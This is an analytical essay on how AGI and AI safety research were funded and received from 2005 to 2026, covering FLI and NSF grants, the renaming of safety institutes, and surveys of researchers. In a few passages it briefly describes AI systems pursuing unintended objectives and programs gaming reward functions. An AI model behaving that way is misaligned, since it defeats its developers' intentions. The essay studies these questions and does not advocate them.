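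In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. In an open letter that month, a large group of leading AI researchers argued that the field's success had made it timely to study how to make AI "robust and beneficial". On 15 January Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015) reported that Elon Musk had given $10 million for a grant programme on the subject after attending the conference. FLI would run the programme, and most of the money would go to technical research.

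The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) was worded very differently from NSF's call. It described the creation of general-purpose human-level or superhuman AI as something that could be the biggest event in human history, and possibly the last. FLI gave priority to research that would keep AI robust and beneficial "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities". But applicants could also work on a near-term problem if its solution was likely to be a first step towards a long-term solution. FLI's examples included proving that a program has the properties its designers want, and keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running.

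FLI also told applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally not be a good candidate for NSF, DARPA (the present name of ARPA) or corporate research budgets. It wanted to pay for research that would otherwise not happen because it was long-term, non-commercial, "speculative or non-mainstream". This is the clearest written statement from the period that conventional funders were unlikely to support long-term safety research. But it is FLI's judgement of other organisations, and FLI had an interest in presenting its programme as filling a gap. The reasons it gave also concern the research itself, not the vocabulary, and a proposal to study machines that may be decades away would be speculative whatever its title.

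First-stage proposals were due on 1 March, about six weeks after the announcement of Musk's gift, and almost 300 arrived. On 1 July, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) announced 37 winning teams. They would share about $7 million over three years, or roughly $2.3 million a year, about 4% of what NSF had planned for its 2007 call.

The winners' topics ranged from AI that learns human preferences by observing people to autonomous weapons and economic policy. Some teams used words that did not appear in NSF's calls. One project, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concerned keeping "superintelligent systems" aligned with human values. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced a £1 million joint grant with Cambridge and referred openly to smarter-than-human AI. At least by 2015, a famous university did not seem to mind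 being associated with the idea.

Almost 300 proposals in six weeks is a lot for a subject with hardly any dedicated funding. Many researchers may have wanted to work on it but not felt free to, or they may simply have applied because money was available. We can't tell which from the number alone. FLI's call offered new money and used new language at the same time, and it followed a letter with prominent signatories.

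The best evidence on this comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had made risks from AI a priority in March 2015 and added $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) grant round. In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), it called FLI's programme the first that explicitly sought to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. It also thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere, which doesn't fit well with FLI's view that its candidates were generally unsuitable for other funders.

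When Open Philanthropy reviewed the round a year and a half into the projects, it judged nine of the 37 both promising and unlikely to have happened without this money. It thought another four were especially likely to help the field grow. Eight more grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and Open Philanthropy thought they were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. It had little confidence in these judgements because it had not studied the projects in depth. Still, they suggest the money produced a fair amount of new work, though probably much less than 37 projects' worth.

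The reviewers had also become more worried about proposals that used the word "safety" for work the researchers would have done anyway. This is the reverse of the British case, where AI researchers dropped a word to get Alvey money. Once a funder pays for work with a particular label, researchers have a reason to add that label, so any later rise in grants that mention "safety" will include some ordinary research under a new title.

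The size of the grants may also have limited what the round could achieve. Many projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. Several applicants considered withdrawing because the application was long and the likely grant was small, and Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. This explanation does not involve taboo vocabulary.

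### How the subject reached NSF in other words

The open letter soon affected public funding. According to Open Philanthropy, Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at NSF, contacted Stuart Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then pressed NSF to include language like FLI's in a call for proposals under its Robust Intelligence programme.

NSF's resulting notice to researchers, *Self-Monitoring and Self-Assessing Intelligent Systems Research*, invited proposals to ensure that intelligent systems "behave as intended", including systems that continue to learn or modify themselves once in use. It suggested research on systems that recognise their own limits, inspect and repair themselves, and change their behaviour when something goes wrong. Much of this would interest someone worried about advanced AI. But the notice doesn't use the terms "AI safety" or "artificial intelligence",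 and it contains nothing like FLI's remark about the last event in human history.

A programme director who had read a letter about the long-term future of AI helped produce a document in the ordinary language of computer engineering. NSF may have toned the language down to avoid ridicule, or it may equally have been writing as research agencies normally do, for readers who needed to know what experiments to propose. Either way, NSF included the subject in a public call.

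NSF set aside no money for long-term safety. Proposals had to compete with all others in the Robust Intelligence programme, and NSF warned that it might return any without a clear link to the programme unreviewed. It is unclear whether the notice changed what NSF funded. The Federation of American Scientists found that the share for robustness and safety was flat from 2018 onwards, but its sample does not include the years before the notice, so there is no earlier share for comparison.

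Dedicated public money came eight years after the Puerto Rico conference. In February 2023 NSF published *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a call for research on systems with machine learning components. The programme had a budget of $20 million over two years, and NSF ran it with Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million and filed its grant under "potential risks from advanced AI".

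NSF used milder terms for the same programme. Its starting point was that AI systems were growing rapidly in size, acquiring new abilities and entering "high-stakes settings". Its description of the research does not use the terms AGI, superintelligence or alignment. But the failures it wanted researchers to prevent included a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is a fair definition of the alignment problem. Such a system performs well but has been given, or has learned, the wrong objective. NSF also asked for methods of examining the internal logic of trained models to find behaviour that ordinary tests would miss.

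The rules of the call probably mattered more than its vocabulary. Applicants had to state precisely what they meant by safety and test their methods on actual learning systems, though small ones were acceptable. These requirements suited researchers who used present-day models as stand-ins for future ones, but would have disadvantaged a purely theoretical project about superintelligence, even one with a respectable title. NSF also excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better general performance. That rule would have helped prevent the kind of relabelling that worried Open Philanthropy after the FLI round.

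NSF's first awards totaled $10.9 million. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the American government, reported that they went to 11 projects, including several on the safety of reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. Judging from these descriptions, most of the work concerned the reliability of systems people could already build. How much it will help with far more capable systems depends on how similar they turn out to be to those.

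By this time, "safety" could appear in the title of a federal programme, but it was still a minor part of what the government funded. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that NSF spent around $20 million a year on programmes devoted to trustworthy AI, out of nearly $800 million for AI research.

### When governments removed the word

Two years later "safety" became a political liability. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said the institute would work with them on evaluating "capabilities and safety risks". In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Axios (2025) reported the following week that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass dismissal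 of recently hired federal employees. Most of the institute's staff were recent hires because the institute was new.

In March 2025, Wired reported that the institute's partners had been told to drop terms such as "AI safety". In April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that President Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and the outside groups they worked with.

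This is much better evidence of pressure on vocabulary than anything from the 2000s, though the pressure came from a government rather than from colleagues. Reporters found it within weeks. If NSF or the European Union had given similar orders about "AGI" in 2005, somebody would probably have kept a copy.

A few days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) reported that the government explicitly dropped societal issues such as bias and AI-generated disinformation from the institute's work. In June 2025 its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

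Some of the work clearly did change. The British institute dropped research on bias and disinformation. In July 2025, WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* reported that the White House planned to remove references to diversity, climate change and misinformation from federal guidelines on AI safety. These subjects mostly concern harm from existing systems. Politicians who attacked "AI safety" in 2025 often seem to have meant these subjects rather than the loss of control over very capable machines.

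Testing of the most advanced models continued. BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that the renamed American centre kept studying cybersecurity risks and biological threats, and reaffirmed its agreements with both companies, which give government researchers early access to new models. NIST had signed those agreements under the centre's earlier name. BABL AI is a private company summarising official announcements, so this is weak evidence about how much testing took place, or how many people remained to do it after the dismissals.

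In May 2026 NIST also renamed the institute's consortium of outside partners, which had started in 2024 with about 200 members, but the effect of that change is harder to judge. The National (2026) reported that the consortium would now concentrate on "AI innovation and adoption", with six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI. Members of such groups could test for dangerous abilities, or they could help companies sell software. FedScoop, which covers government technology, noted that the consortium had grown to about 280 members but that its work had never been clear. If so, outsiders can't tell whether the new name changed that work.

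In Britain, public money for alignment research has grown since the institute dropped "safety" from its name. Granted AI, a company that advises grant applicants, lists £27 million in alignment grants as part of a wider British investment in AI research. This figure comes from a vendor's summary rather than a budget document, and it doesn't show which projects won. Still, the British government was willing to label a grant programme "alignment", a word at least as closely tied to worries about very capable AI as "safety" is.

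## How were "AGI" and "human-level AI" received at conferences and in hiring?

Most complaints about how the word "AGI" was received concern colleagues, not funders. Early users of the term remember researchers at conferences rolling their eyes or walking away. But in the same years, well-known computer scientists were discussing "human-level AI" at major conferences and in the field's main magazine. The two terms mean roughly the same thing, so some of the hostility was probably towards the people who said "AGI" rather than the idea.

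### Why AGI got its own name

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, edited the book that put the term "AGI" into circulation. Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed him for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. Goertzel had wanted to build thinking machines since childhood, but he took his PhD in mathematics, partly because he found that computer science departments in the 1980s worked on narrow problems. He privately called his interest "real AI". Until about 2002 he did not try to gather a community around it, because the prospect "just seemed hopeless".

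Goertzel then began collecting chapters from researchers with ambitious projects on general or human-level intelligence. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he says he knew the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial because it implied that everyone else's AI was fake. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizzazz but had no better suggestion. He later learned that another researcher, Mark Gubrud, had already used the term in passing.

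The term "AGI" began as the more tactful of two options. Goertzel wanted to announce an ambition without insulting people who didn't share it, whereas the British planners who came up with "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" had wanted to hide theirs. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (MIT Technology Review), quotes Legg as saying that he had no especially clear definition in mind and was thinking of a field of study.

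Goertzel had two reasons for wanting a separate field. He told Muehlhauser that a main goal was to attract money and volunteers to his own projects. He also thought that earlier writers on human-level AI, such as John McCarthy and Nils Nilsson, tended to tie the goal to a particular method, and he wanted a community open to any. He therefore chose not to build on their work. This may have been a mistake if he wanted acceptance, since they were among the most respected people in AI. Some researchers from the traditional American field joined him anyway.

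Goertzel organised the community with Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality. Goertzel had persuaded him that AGI could solve the biology of ageing. Klein tried to raise money for Goertzel's research but had little success with investors, so he decided that they should first raise the profile of AGI in general. In 2006 they held a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, which they paid for themselves. The first full AGI conference followed in 2008 at the University of Memphis, and there has been one every year since.

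Goertzel says he fully realised at the 2006 workshop that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even AGI projects, that they did not discuss openly "because of the reputation risk". This is direct testimony of self-censorship from someone who met the researchers concerned. But he had recruited the participants from his own social network, which was then fairly small, and people who come to a workshop on AGI will mostly be interested in AGI. He therefore could not have learned there how common the secret interest was among AI researchers. He also does not say that any of them were hiding worries about AGI, only that they were hiding a wish to build it.

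Muehlhauser asked Goertzel for advice on founding a field of "Friendly AI", MIRI's name for research on making very capable AI safe for humans. Goertzel asked in reply whether researchers were already doing such work under another label, or longed to do it but felt inhibited by stigma. If so, MIRI's position resembled his own ten years earlier, but otherwise MIRI had a harder job. Goertzel evidently did not know which was true. A taboo on the word "AGI" could have silenced many people who wanted to build it while suppressing very little safety research, because hardly anyone may have wanted to do any.

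Goertzel and Muehlhauser agreed that the new field's name was a problem. Goertzel thought "Friendly AI" was unlikely to catch on among researchers or in the media. Muehlhauser also thought it was a poor term, but he objected even more strongly to "Safe AI". Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals used "robust and beneficial", which included the word Goertzel had said he often gravitated towards.

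### What the early users remember

Legg co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, in 2010. In about 2020 he told Heaven that anyone who brought up AGI in the early 2000s belonged to "the lunatic fringe". He said DeepMind's founders still met "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences" when they set up the company. By 2020 he thought the term was "coming in from the cold". He repeated the story in February 2022 on the company's podcast, excerpted in *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022). He said people in the field would roll their eyes and walk away, which had happened to him several times, though fewer people did it every year.

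Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped create AlexNet, told MIT Technology Review that AGI used to be a dirty word. In the same article, Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, said she had thought of superintelligence as something "you definitely shouldn't mention if you want to be taken seriously in public", but had recently noticed the heads of technology companies using the word freely. Grace was describing a rule she believed existed, and she gave no example of anyone who had suffered for breaking it, so her remark is better evidence that people avoided the word than that using it harmed them.

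The eye-rolling Legg described was a mild penalty, and a founder whose company has its own investors can put up with it more easily than a student looking for a first job. The witnesses are also fairly close to one another. Legg had worked for Goertzel and gave him the term. Heaven argues that AGI resembles a conspiracy theory that moved from the fringe into the mainstream, so stories of early ridicule suit both his argument and the founders.

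Sutskever gave a fuller explanation in *Opening Remarks*, a talk at a workshop meant to introduce mainstream ML researchers to alignment. He mentioned the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, so the talk dates from 2023 or later. He told them that AGI was "no longer a dirty word" and that the division between their field and alignment research stemmed from the AI winter. By his account, the pioneers of the 1940s and 1950s wrongly expected human-level AI within a few years. Computers were then far too slow for machine learning to do anything impressive, so its researchers became pessimistic and learned to admire any progress at all. They could barely get a program to recognise tiny images of digits, and speculation about superintelligence seemed too crazy to take seriously.

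In this account, the word became dirty because people did not believe in AGI. Sutskever even thought the attitude had been valid in the 1990s and 2000s, and perhaps in the early 2010s, but he complained that it "had outlived its usefulness" by the end of that decade. Legg similarly recalled on the podcast that powerful AGI had seemed very far away. Their explanations mostly support the view that researchers stayed away because they thought AGI was remote, rather than because the word was taboo, though both men are often quoted as witnesses to such a taboo. At most, Sutskever's version leaves room for a taboo that lasted some years after the reasons for it had gone.

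David Krueger's memoir, *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), describes the same period from a student's perspective. Krueger joined the University of Montreal in 2013 for a master's degree in deep learning. At first he kept quiet about his fear of human extinction because he wasn't sure how people would react. Then, over drinks, a labmate asked the table what would happen once AI became superhuman. Krueger said it would probably "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

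The labmate had brought up superhuman AI without apparent embarrassment. People at the table accepted the subject but were shocked by the prediction. Krueger also had the impression that his colleagues had hardly thought about the question before, which is closer to lack of interest than to fear of a word.

The argument became more heated after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors and a leading figure in deep learning, sent the research group a broadcast interview in which he played down the danger. Krueger, then a master's student, disagreed on the group's mailing list. The discussion ran to 66 replies, of which Krueger wrote 21 and Bengio 11. Krueger remembers that almost everyone he spoke to about the risk then openly mocked him or called him crazy. Bengio was still willing to discuss the subject, however, and Krueger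 later did a PhD at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal.

In the second part of *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger writes that by about 2016 the mockery had mostly given way to polite indifference. He would tell a stranger at a conference that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, and the stranger would say that was cool and describe a computer vision project. He felt that people treated him like a member of a cult whose beliefs they would rather not hear about. It had become acceptable to say that one worked on "AI safety", but few people were curious about why.

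Some caution survived into the 2020s. Krueger writes in the third part of *Diary of a Doomer* that "an aura of taboo remained" around extinction, and that worried researchers would drop hints to see how others reacted before saying more. If two people hint and both back off, each concludes that the other is unconcerned, which is how pluralistic ignorance would sustain itself. But by then the sensitive subject was extinction, and a researcher who avoided the term "AGI" could still have faced the same awkwardness.

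Memories like these probably overstate how common rejection was. Someone who walks away mid-conversation is easier to remember than twenty people who nod and change the subject. Journalists also seek out founders who succeeded, and early ridicule makes their success seem more impressive. The best witnesses would be people who gave up on the subject because of the reaction, but they don't run famous companies and few reporters look for them. The people who were dismissive have not been heard from much either. Some may have objected to the term, others to a start-up that promised AGI or to a particular forecast.

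The dates in these recollections are also unreliable. Legg placed the "lunatic fringe" in the early 2000s when he spoke to Heaven, but on the podcast he applied the phrase to the years around 2010 to 2012. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, although it came out in 2007. He also says he first met Gubrud at an AGI conference in 2010, but he had told Muehlhauser it was in 2009. These are ordinary slips, but the claim is about delay, and a delay measured from memory could easily be wrong by several years.

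### The same goal at mainstream conferences

Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, is one of the sceptics in Heaven's article. He told Heaven that he had thought the idea was loony. Yet in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter to readers of his newsletter, Ng wrote that he had always considered building AGI "one of the grandest challenges of our time" and that nearly 17 years earlier he had co-organised a NeurIPS workshop on building human-level AI.

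That workshop took place at the ML community's conference in about 2005, slightly before Goertzel's gathering in Bethesda. Ng was then an assistant professor at Stanford, early in his career, and the workshop evidently did it no lasting damage. One case cannot show that the subject was safe for everybody, and a young professor at Stanford has more protection than most. But Ng's case is hard to reconcile with a general ban on talking about human-level AI in machine learning.

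Ng's two statements don't necessarily conflict. He may have thought the goal worthwhile but the confident predictions loony, or he may have changed his mind. Many researchers could have held both opinions at once, and a founder pitching AGI to them at a conference would have heard only their low opinion of the predictions.

Ng, who was outside the founders' circle, also confirmed in his letter that association with AGI did some damage to reputations. He wrote that AGI was controversial when he ran the workshop, and that only a very small group of deep learning researchers worked on algorithms that might help to mimic how the brain learns. But he blamed the later silence on hype from entrepreneurs and business leaders, who about a decade before the letter had oversold AGI so heavily that "many respectable scientists" became reluctant to talk about it. He compared this to cold fusion, which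 for a time even responsible scientists could not discuss without risking their reputations.

Sutskever thought the taboo was left over from the AI winter, but Ng described it as a reaction to salesmanship in the early 2010s. Legg, in contrast, remembers the eye-rolling becoming less common in those years. Perhaps outright disbelief was fading while careful people grew more wary of sounding like promoters. If Ng is right, the people who used the term "AGI" most loudly helped make it disreputable, and more talk of AGI would not have removed the taboo.

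Established figures outside machine learning wrote openly about human-level AI as a goal. In 2005 Nilsson published "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" in AI Magazine, which is published by the AAAI, the main American AI society. He argued that human-level AI would be able to do most of the jobs people are paid for, and that researchers should work towards it by building general systems that could be taught, instead of a separate program for each job. The title suggests that he expected some readers to find the subject unserious. But Nilsson was a retired Stanford professor and a former president of the AAAI, so a graduate student making the same argument might have been received differently.

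In 2008 and 2009, the AAAI held a panel on long-term AI futures, commissioned by its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. Leading researchers discussed, among other things, whether people might lose control of AI systems. On the whole they doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves, or any large-scale loss of control. But they thought more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, to avoid surprises.

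The panel is strong evidence against the idea that long-term risk was unmentionable. The field's main American society put the subject on its agenda on its own initiative, six years before the Puerto Rico conference. The panel is also fairly direct evidence of disbelief, since senior people considered the danger and said they doubted it. It did not produce a large research programme, and dedicated grants came only in 2015. A ban on discussion is not a very good explanation for that delay.

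By 2018, researchers could use "AGI" and "safety" together in a paper title at a leading conference. Tom Everitt, Gary Lea and Marcus Hutter published "AGI Safety Literature Review" at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Hutter had written for Goertzel's original book and was prominent at the AGI conferences, so he already belonged to the circle that used the term. By then there was also enough existing work to survey.

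Unlike the phrenologists, the AGI circle was not shut out. The AAAI let the AGI conference advertise in its magazine and send postcards to its members. AI Magazine published a paper on AGI by Goertzel and several co-authors, some of them from firms such as IBM. Goertzel told Heaven that the organisers often coordinated their conference with the AAAI's and with IJCAI. He credits the yearly meetings, which drew more students each time, with keeping the term in use.

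Even so, researchers had reasons to keep their distance from this group that had little to do with general intelligence. Klein was campaigning for immortality, and Goertzel was vice chairman of Humanity+, a futurist organisation. A researcher who avoided the term "AGI" may have been avoiding association with such causes. The same researcher could, without that worry, have attended Ng's workshop or applied to the National Science Foundation, which was funding a meeting on "Human Level AI" in 2007.

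Affiliation could also count against people with excellent credentials. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, spoke about the risks of advanced AI on a panel at IJCAI in 2013. In Krueger's part of the field, colleagues dismissed him as a researcher in "GOFAI", or "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that machine learning had replaced. Russell had avoided futurist circles but still belonged to the wrong school for this audience, so better wording would not have helped him much.

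Senior AI researchers could discuss "human-level AI" without taking on the bad reputation of the term "AGI", but young deep learning researchers had stopped listening to many of them. The researchers they did listen to, such as Bengio, thought at the time that concern about risk came from reading too much science fiction. That concern may therefore have spread slowly even though no group was silent about it.

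### What the counts measure

The Atlantic reported in December 2025 that only two of the 5,630 papers at that year's NeurIPS had "AGI" in the title. By then the heads of the largest AI companies were talking about AGI constantly, so the word was hardly taboo. Titles usually name a method or a result, so a researcher who has made a language model cheaper to train has no reason to mention AGI in the title, even if they joined the field to build it.

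The figure would be more informative as part of a series. If "AGI" had been common in titles and then disappeared, or if it were common in submissions but rare in accepted papers, a taboo would be one possible reason. A useful count would also include related terms such as "superintelligence", "general agents" and "alignment", because a paper about controlling very capable systems can easily use one of those instead.

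Leo Gao, writing as nablatheta in *My hobby*, describes claiming to friends in late 2024 that half the people at NeurIPS would not know what AGI was. Gao then stopped people at random at the conference and asked them what the letters stood for. Of the 38 who answered, 63% knew, and some found the question so basic that they suspected a trick. Wrong guesses included "artificial generative intelligence" and "Amazon general intelligence".

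With so few people, the margin of error is wide, even if we treat them as a random sample:

$$0.63 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{38}} \approx 0.63 \pm 0.15$$

The true share could plausibly have been between about 48% and 78%. Gao repeated the survey with 115 people at NeurIPS in 2025, but gives no percentage for that round in the text of the post.

A taboo works only on people who know the word and expect trouble if they say it, so the researcher who guessed that "AGI" stood for "Amazon general intelligence" was not self-censoring. That person may still have known the idea well as "human-level AI", since Gao asked only what the letters stood for. If the word had been taboo in 2024, one would expect people to recognise it and become awkward about it, but Gao reports confusion rather than embarrassment.

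Many of the researchers at NeurIPS in 2024 who couldn't say what AGI stands for were probably absorbed in other problems. When one generation avoids a term, the next may not learn it, as happened to some extent with neural networks. That explanation is less convincing here, because newspapers were full of the term by 2024 and researchers could have learned it without a supervisor. Gao's result suggests that people who talk about AGI every day overestimate how much the rest of the field thinks about it, and that they may mistake unfamiliarity for disapproval.

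### Jobs, supervisors and credit

Legg said on the podcast that some of the people who walked away applied for jobs at DeepMind years later. He did not say how many, or whether they had come to believe in AGI or just wanted to work at a successful laboratory. Either way, once the technology and the money had arrived, DeepMind's association with AGI no longer kept them from applying.

Companies could hire for AGI more freely than universities, because a founder needs to convince only a few investors, while a university department has to satisfy a committee and usually outside referees. Goertzel told MIT Technology Review that he once spent a day trying "to drum AGI into" the investor Peter Thiel's head. Thiel, who later became one of the first large backers of DeepMind, was also hearing from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, that AGI would kill everybody. Klein's failure with other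 investors shows that the word did not guarantee funding, but one wealthy believer was enough to start a laboratory that could hire people to work on AGI under that name.

Krueger writes in *Diary of a Doomer* that, as interest in alignment grew around 2020, there was a phase when students wanted to work on it but their professors told them it was a waste of time. He recalls having this conversation about half a dozen times at every AI conference he attended. He had seen the same thing in the early days of deep learning.

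Discouragement from a supervisor is more serious than eye-rolling, since a supervisor can effectively stop a project. But "a waste of time" is a judgement about the work, and renaming the project would not obviously have changed it. Krueger does not say how many students gave in. The phase seems to have been short, because within a few years researchers needed alignment methods to make large language models useful, and the field accepted alignment as a core technical problem. A student who lost two or three years to bad advice in 2020 was harmed, but that loss is much smaller than the decades alleged in the broader claim.

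Krueger's own career is a counter-example. He became an assistant professor at Cambridge after years of arguing about extinction with anyone who would listen. *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination* describes a research group there that had seven PhD students and focused on aligning deep learning systems. But Cambridge already had a centre for the study of existential risk, and it hired him after 2020, when language models had begun to make the subject attractive. His appointment is therefore weak evidence of what a department would have done in 2008.

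Some obstacles to an academic career in AGI did not depend on anyone's disapproval. The field's journal was not in the Science Citation Index, a standard list of journals, and Goertzel told Muehlhauser that many academics get "university brownie points" only for papers in journals on that list. A young researcher could publish good work in the AGI journal and get no credit for it from a committee that had nothing against AGI. New specialties often have this problem, which gives researchers a reason to choose established topics.

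Many of the people most worried about advanced AI did not try to join university departments. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how they built their own intellectual ecosystem, free of academia's baggage but perhaps also without some of its strengths. This makes the hiring evidence hard to interpret. None of the accounts here includes a candidate whom a department rejected for saying "AGI", but people who never applied could not have been rejected. Some may have stayed away because they expected a hostile committee, and others because they could start on the problem straight away at MIRI or DeepMind.

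## What do interviews and surveys say about why researchers stayed away?

By 2023 several groups had asked machine learning researchers what they thought about very capable AI and its dangers. Many said they had never come across the arguments about these dangers. Others had objections, thought AGI was too far off, or didn't see what they could do about the risk. None of these studies was designed to measure fear of using certain words, so they offer only indirect evidence of it.

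### Asking about AGI without saying "AGI"

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford with ties to the AI safety community, collected the most detailed answers. *Interviews* (2023) describes Gates's conversations with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates drew 92 of them at random from submissions to the 2021 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, another leading ML conference, and added five on recommendation. The conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The median interviewee was about 30 years old, and PhD students were the largest group. Half of those who had begun a PhD had started within the previous six years, so most had entered the field well after AlexNet and few could have remembered an AI winter.

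Gates's standard question described AGI without using the term. Gates asked interviewees to imagine that money, talent and better hardware kept pouring into AI, and then to say whether this would ever lead to systems, such as a "CEO AI" or a "scientist AI", general enough to replace all current human jobs. The term sometimes came up later, but interviewees could answer the main question without endorsing it.

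At some point in the interview, 73 of the 97 (75%) said that such systems would come. Nine of the 73 also said at another point that they wouldn't. Among the 73, 32% expected them within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later still, while 28% gave a very wide range. (Some people gave more than one answer.)

Most of these researchers accepted the idea when Gates put it in plain words, but many didn't expect it until after their own careers had ended. Someone who expects AGI in 2150 has little reason to work on its safety now, with or without a taboo. Gates did not ask a comparison group the same question using the term "AGI", so we can't tell whether the term would have lowered the 75%.

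### Most had never heard of alignment

Of the interviewees, 76% had heard of "AI safety" in some form, but only 41% had heard of "AI alignment". Gates then presented the basic argument for worrying about alignment, which is that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. For example, Gates asked interviewees to imagine telling a CEO AI to maximise profit and try not to exploit anyone.

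Fifty-five people accepted this argument at some point, 40 never did, and two gave no answer. This count is generous, since at least 18 of the 55 also called the argument invalid at another point. The coding was also rough, because one person did most of it without blinding and Gates did not check all of it.

Of the 55 who accepted the argument, 30 had not heard of AI alignment. They can hardly have been censoring an interest in something called AI alignment, though some may have known the idea by another name. Acceptance was only slightly higher among those who had heard of alignment (roughly six in ten) than among those who hadn't (slightly more than half). Hearing the argument was evidently enough for some researchers to see merit in it.

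In a comment on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates wrote that most people in the large sample had not thought much about the world more than 50 years ahead. A reader of the post, however, had the impression that many AI researchers had read at least part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Gates's evidence is better because the sample was mostly random, while the reader was relying on personal acquaintance.

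An earlier taboo could still explain some of this ignorance, but so could specialisation, and the same is true of the people in Leo Gao's corridor surveys who could not say what AGI stood for. Computer vision researchers were the least likely of Gates's interviewees to have heard of AI safety, and 57% of them never accepted the alignment argument, compared with 30% of reinforcement learning researchers. Reinforcement learning researchers write reward functions and have often seen a program find an unintended way to score points, which may be why the argument seemed more natural to them. Each group had only about 20 people, so chance could explain much of the difference.

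The interviewer may also have influenced the answers. Gates thought that the interviewer's attitude mattered a lot, and that being friendly, knowing the arguments well and having academic status had helped. Some interviewees may have agreed out of politeness. But a researcher could admit a hidden worry more safely in a private conversation with a sympathetic stranger than almost anywhere else.

### Many who accepted the argument still didn't want the work

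Gates also asked some interviewees, in varying words, whether they would work on alignment, and 55 gave some kind of answer (not the same 55 who accepted the argument). Three already worked on long-term safety and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or to have a more specific research question or incentives to do the work.

Most of the others said no. They had different priorities, interests, skills or jobs, and felt the problem was not theirs to address. Some wanted to see examples of it in current systems first. Others thought they were too far from the forefront of such research to be a good fit.

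Disbelief does not explain all of these refusals. Fifty people gave usable answers about both the argument and working on alignment. Of the 37 who had accepted the argument, 25 did not want to work on alignment, and the other 12, about a third, were interested or already doing so. Of the 13 who had not accepted it, four were interested, also about a third. These 13 were probably unusually open-minded, because Gates tended to skip the question about working on alignment with people who rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never come, to avoid frustrating them.

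People often think a problem matters and leave it to others. A machine translation specialist may be very worried about climate change and still have no plans to study it. So some researchers who accepted the alignment argument but worked on something else may have done so for reasons other than fear.

Interest was also a poor predictor of action. Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees about five months later, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take new action in their work. None of the 13 who had expressed interest was among the 12. Counting those 13 as safety researchers lost to the field would therefore probably overestimate the loss.

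People who rejected the alignment argument usually expected that ordinary progress would solve the problem, that developers would test systems before releasing them, or that nobody would write an objective that led to such trouble. Seventeen people said misuse was a bigger problem, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Seven said that making AGI safe would require knowing what type of AGI it was. A more respectable name for AGI wouldn't answer that last objection, which is about whether there is anything to work on yet.

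Gates found that the randomly sampled interviewees generally reasoned less carefully than the few people chosen for their views on safety. We would expect this if many of the interviewees were improvising a reply to an argument they had just heard.

### Status and incentives in the transcripts

Eighty-three interviewees let Gates share anonymised transcripts, and some talked about careers. In *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*, a computational neuroscientist completely agreed with the alignment argument but expected general AI to be more than 50 years away. The interviewee complained that the vast majority of papers at major conferences only compare a method's scores with its competitors' and do not examine what the network has learned, and blamed "the funding structure, and the incentive structure for the scientists".

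The complaint was about research on how networks work, which many people now consider part of advanced-system safety. This pressure has nothing to do with vocabulary. If reviewers and employers reward better scores, a paper that explains a network without improving its score is at a disadvantage. The neuroscientist was probably not alone, since Gates also thought that an essay about incentives in machine learning echoed things interviewees sometimes said.

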